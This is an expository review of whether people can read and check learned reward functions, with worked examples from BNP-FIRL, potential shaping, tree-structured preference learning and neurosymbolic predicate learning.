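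A short reward may still be hard to predict. If the reward is 1 whenever stable(x) holds and a neural network computes "stable", a reader can't tell which towers will count. A reward of −1.49 for building on any red block is predictable, but a reader can't tell from it that the expert was really avoiding fragile blocks. A reward that readers can check may also be unfaithful. For example, Munzer and colleagues' stack tree penalised putting blocks on the floor, and a reader who knows the task can see that this is wrong.

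IRL papers usually show that a reward is short and then assert that people can understand it. Choi and Kim call BNP-FIRL's conjunctions "readily interpretable", and Munzer and colleagues say that people can understand relational rewards, but neither team tested this on readers. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, argue that simple models with few states suit human reasoning best. Their example is progressive dementia, which medical researchers often model with two to four states. This is evidence that experts like to work with such models, but not that they would read a learned one correctly. Jarrett and colleagues also observe that most IRL research treats the reward mainly as a mathematical step towards copying the demonstrator, which may explain why so few researchers have tested whether people can understand it.

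### A preference that does not exist

BNP-FIRL's learned reward for objectworld is a useful test case because Choi and Kim wrote the true reward themselves. Two of the learned reward's four terms involve colour 3, which the true reward ignores. These two terms make one penalty larger in cells less than nine cells from colour 3 and add a bonus of 0.51 everywhere else. A reader would wrongly conclude that the expert dislikes colour 3.

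The share of the grid this affects depends on the number of colour-3 objects, which Choi and Kim do not give. If the objects are placed at random and distance is measured in a straight line, about 19% of cells are less than nine cells from a colour-3 object when the grid has one such object, 64% when it has five and 86% when it has ten.

The effect on behaviour is smaller than the formula suggests. Suppose that moves never fail, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and an agent has to cross $k$ penalty cells to reach a bonus cell where it can stay. If the penalty is $\rho$ times the bonus, the trip is worthwhile when

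$$0.9^k > \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The true ratio is 2, so the agent should cross up to three penalty cells. The learned ratio is 2.19 near colour 3, which also allows three, and 1.34 away from colour 3, which allows five. A single object of colour 1 creates a penalty area only five cells wide, and the bonus area around an object of colour 2 is three cells wide, so the agent has to cross at most one penalty cell to reach a bonus cell. Crossing is worthwhile under both rewards. The best action differs between them only where several objects of colour 1 are close together and colour 3 is far away.

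Because of the 0.51 term, an agent with the learned reward moves away from colour 3 when there is no bonus cell on the grid. This loses no value under the true reward, which is zero in every cell away from colour 1, so Choi and Kim's measure of lost value would not detect it. But someone watching the agent would see it avoid colour 3 and might take this as confirmation of the formula.

A reader can recognise the mistake only by already knowing that colour 3 is irrelevant. Nobody knows this kind of thing about the San Francisco taxi drivers, whose learned features Choi and Kim describe as "fairly intuitive". BNP-FIRL allows a partial check because its sampler produces many formulas. If colour 3 appeared in only a few of them, a reader would have reason to doubt that it matters. But Choi and Kim show only one formula, and it differs slightly from the averaged reward their agent uses.

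### Opposite readings of the same behaviour

Potential shaping can mislead a reader even when the learner has made no estimation error. Take the true objectworld reward and let the potential be 5 in cells less than nine cells from colour 3, and 0 elsewhere. Call the shaped reward A. Reward B is the same except that the potential is −5. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the shaping adds these amounts:

| What the agent does | Added in reward A | Added in reward B |
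|---|---|---|
| Moves to within nine cells of colour 3 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Stays within nine cells | −0.5 per step | +0.5 per step |
| Moves out of range | −5 | +5 |
| Stays out of range | 0 | 0 |

Reward A seems to describe someone who is keen to approach colour 3 and hates to leave it, and reward B seems to describe the reverse. Yet both have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Under A, for example, an agent that approaches colour 3 and stays there gains 4.5 at once and then loses 0.5 per step. The discounted losses add up to 4.5 and cancel the gain. Watching the agent would therefore never reveal an error in either reward.

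BNP-FIRL could not have returned A or B, because its objectworld rewards depend only on the current state. Its false preference about colour 3 probably comes from the limited demonstrations instead.

The same ambiguity affects people who learn about a reward by watching an agent. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a 2024 Carnegie Mellon thesis, is about teaching people an agent's reward function this way. Agents with rewards A and B would give the same demonstrations in this environment, so a person could not tell from them which reward the agent has.

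People can also test a reward without reading it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, assess whether a reward function matches a person's ranking of behaviours. Rewards A and B would rank any two endless routes from the same cell identically, so they would get the same result. This is an advantage for someone who only wants the agent to behave well, but the test can't show which formula describes what the expert cares about.

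### Tests of reward explanations

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) planned experiments on how well people understand rewards that are weighted sums of features. An explanation can present the features and weights or show the resulting behaviour. To test understanding, researchers can ask people to describe how the robot decides, pick out and weight the relevant features, choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate the best behaviour themselves. Sanneman and Shah warn that people may understand all the weights and still be unable to turn them into a plan. They expected features and weights to work better in simple domains and demonstrations of behaviour to work better in complex ones.

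*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that rewards with more features led to higher workload and poorer understanding, but that presenting the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Combining features into broader concepts was the next most effective approach, and was also associated with lower workload when the reward was complex.

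Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, ran a factor analysis of different measures of agreement between people and agents. She found two components, one for how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's and one for how closely the resulting policies match. Knowing a reward's formula is therefore partly separate from knowing what behaviour it leads to.

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) found a case where better explanations improved only one of them. They explained rewards with heat maps that merged similar situations into one to eight groups. In the first experiment, 51 people learned about rewards on a 5 × 5 grid. In the second, 47 people learned how much different colours were worth and then collected coloured samples along a path.

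Participants ranked features by importance and chose the best path they could. The ranking score is the number of pairwise comparisons shared by the participant's ranking and the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons in the two rankings combined. For example, someone who reverses one of three comparisons scores 2/4, or 0.5. The path score runs from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

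The table shows how these scores correlated with the heat map's distortion, which is the error in predicting the reward from the map. A strong negative correlation means that people understood a map better when it was more accurate.

| Reward | Ranking features | Choosing a path |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid, values falling with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours, smoothly varying values | −0.47 | not significant |
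| Colours, values in steps | −0.40 | not significant |

More accurate maps helped people rank features in all four cases but helped them choose a path only on the grid. There the heat map covered the squares people had to cross, whereas in the colour experiment they had to transfer the information to a separate grid. Sanneman and colleagues add that some participants guessed the best path even with a useless map. More complex maps increased workload in both experiments.

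*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) also found that one kind of explanation may not be enough. It tested how well 124 non-experts understood a game-playing agent when given saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that most affect the agent's decisions, and bars showing the predicted reward of each type. Understanding improved significantly only when people had both.

These studies measure how well people understand a reward or an agent, but they do not ask people to find mistakes in a learned reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot look for them instead. In a user study with a real robot arm, the robot requests corrective demonstrations in three ways: without explanation, after acting on its current reward, or after naming a feature it is uncertain about. The researchers hypothesize that naming the feature leads to more useful demonstrations. The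 robot needs a name for the problem to give such an explanation, so this approach would not help a robot that has no feature for fragility.

### Finding errors in tree-shaped rewards

The most detailed example of someone finding an error by reading a learned reward comes from research on decision trees. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn from preferences instead of demonstrations. People watch pairs of recorded behaviours and indicate which is better. The algorithm then works in three steps:

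1. It estimates a score for each recording from the comparisons and divides it evenly among the recording's time steps.
2. It grows a tree that groups situations with similar scores. Each test in the tree compares one variable with a threshold, and each leaf gives a reward.
3. It prunes the tree, trading accuracy against the number of leaves.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks with 600 to 620 comparisons each, about an hour of human time. In one version, a program answered according to the true reward, and in another, 62 people who had no direct knowledge of that reward gave the answers. The table compares the resulting agents with an agent trained on the true reward.

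| Task | Answers from a program | Answers from people |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | as good | slightly worse |
| Land a spacecraft | slightly worse | slightly worse |
| Reach food in a maze with lava | slightly worse | failed |
| Drive a car to a goal | as good | failed |

Using a tree therefore reduces performance little or not at all when the answers are accurate. Both versions used the same recordings, so the human answers must have contributed to the failures, perhaps because people distinguished less precisely between similar recordings.

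The tree for the driving task shows what went wrong. Its first two tests sensibly give the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84. But farther away, the tree penalises leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and, inside the corridor, rewards facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue trace the corridor to the recordings. The car always started facing right, which made goals on that side easier to reach, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. Staying in the corridor therefore often accompanied success, and the learner included it in the reward although it was not part of the goal.

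This error would be hard to find in the weights of a neural network. But Bewley and Lecue had designed the method, knew how each episode began and had already seen the agent fail. They did not test whether the 62 participants, or anyone else without this background, could find the error in the tree.

In another experiment, one person gave feedback while the spacecraft agent was learning. The first tree rewarded being close to the ground regardless of speed, and the agent crashed. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same amount of feedback over more of the training, the new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55 and the agent landed softly. The first tree was easy to read, and its error was obvious to anyone who knew what a landing should look like. The person giving feedback could have corrected it earlier if they had seen the tree during training.

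Later work improved the method's performance more than it strengthened the evidence that people can read its output. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, found trees broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult tasks with many variables, even when feedback was limited or corrupted. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, trained the whole tree by gradient descent, which let them learn rewards from images. They reported that the results were often interpretable.

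Researchers disagree somewhat about whether this kind of training keeps trees readable. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids gradient-based methods because they produce tests that combine several features, which are much harder to interpret when there are many variables. Its own evidence on readability is also thin, since it calls one benefit to the tree's interpretability anecdotal.

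### When a neural network computes the predicates

A test such as "altitude below 2" has a fixed meaning, but the meaning of "the scissors are close to the person" depends on what counts as close. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn such predicates from images with a system called NEUPRO. Experts write the safety rules, so this is not IRL, but the meaning of a learned relational reward would also depend on its predicates.

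A rule in NEUPRO might be that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding a sharp object close to a person. An object detector finds the objects, and a network estimates the probability of each ground atom, such as holding(robot, scissors). NEUPRO multiplies the probabilities of atoms joined by "and", compares the rule's output with a label for the scene, and uses the error to train the network. It judged 92% of test scenes correctly across seven tasks with real robots. Using readable rules did not reduce accuracy compared with a separate black-box classifier for each task. NEUPRO was more accurate on six tasks and equally accurate on the seventh.

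For each unsafe scene, NEUPRO can list the atoms that triggered the rule. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a robot holding scissors near a person, but they did not test the explanations on readers. When the network gets an atom wrong, the explanation can be false but just as clear. If the detector misses a person, NEUPRO has no information about that person.

Labels for whole scenes may not even determine which predicate is which. Suppose "holding" and "close" appear in only one rule, which joins them with "and", and the network receives the same inputs for both. The network could then learn each predicate under the other's name, and the rule would still fit every label. Using the predicates in separate rules, or adding some labels for individual predicates, can prevent this.

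Ye and colleagues tested eight predicates separately, and NEUPRO was more accurate than two vision-language models. However, they used only five test images per predicate. With one judgement per image, even five correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level.

A misread predicate can also create a false reward, as Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) explain in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*. A world model is a learned simulator in which an agent can plan. Theirs predicts a few symbolic facts from images, such as the agent's coordinates, and the reward depends only on these facts:

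$$\hat R(z) = \sum_s R(s)\, p(s \mid z)$$

where $z$ is the model's internal state, $s$ is a possible set of symbolic facts and $R$ is the reward formula. A designer can replace $R$ with a new goal without retraining the simulator.

In one version, Tamassia and colleagues labelled the agent's position only at the centres of four rooms. They point out that the network may then learn to output one of those four positions wherever the agent is. If it outputs the centre of the bottom-left room when the agent is in a doorway, and a designer makes that centre the new goal, the agent will expect a reward for standing in the doorway, even though the formula "1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere" is correct and easy to read. To make this less likely, Tamassia and colleagues discourage overconfident predictions during training.

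They tested whether agents could reach new goals by planning in the learned simulator. With positions labelled everywhere, 75.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 69.6% with partial labels and 79.3% with a perfect simulator. Since about a fifth of attempts failed even in the perfect simulator, most failures probably came from the limited search. The differences were larger on some tasks. On the easiest task in the larger 3D world, success fell from 89% with full labels to 44% with partial ones, though each figure comes from only nine attempts.

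They also trained a version without position labels. Its network could use the coordinates in any way that predicted the training reward, so "x = 3, y = 5" might not refer to a place on the map. Someone reading the reward formula could not tell from it whether the coordinates did.
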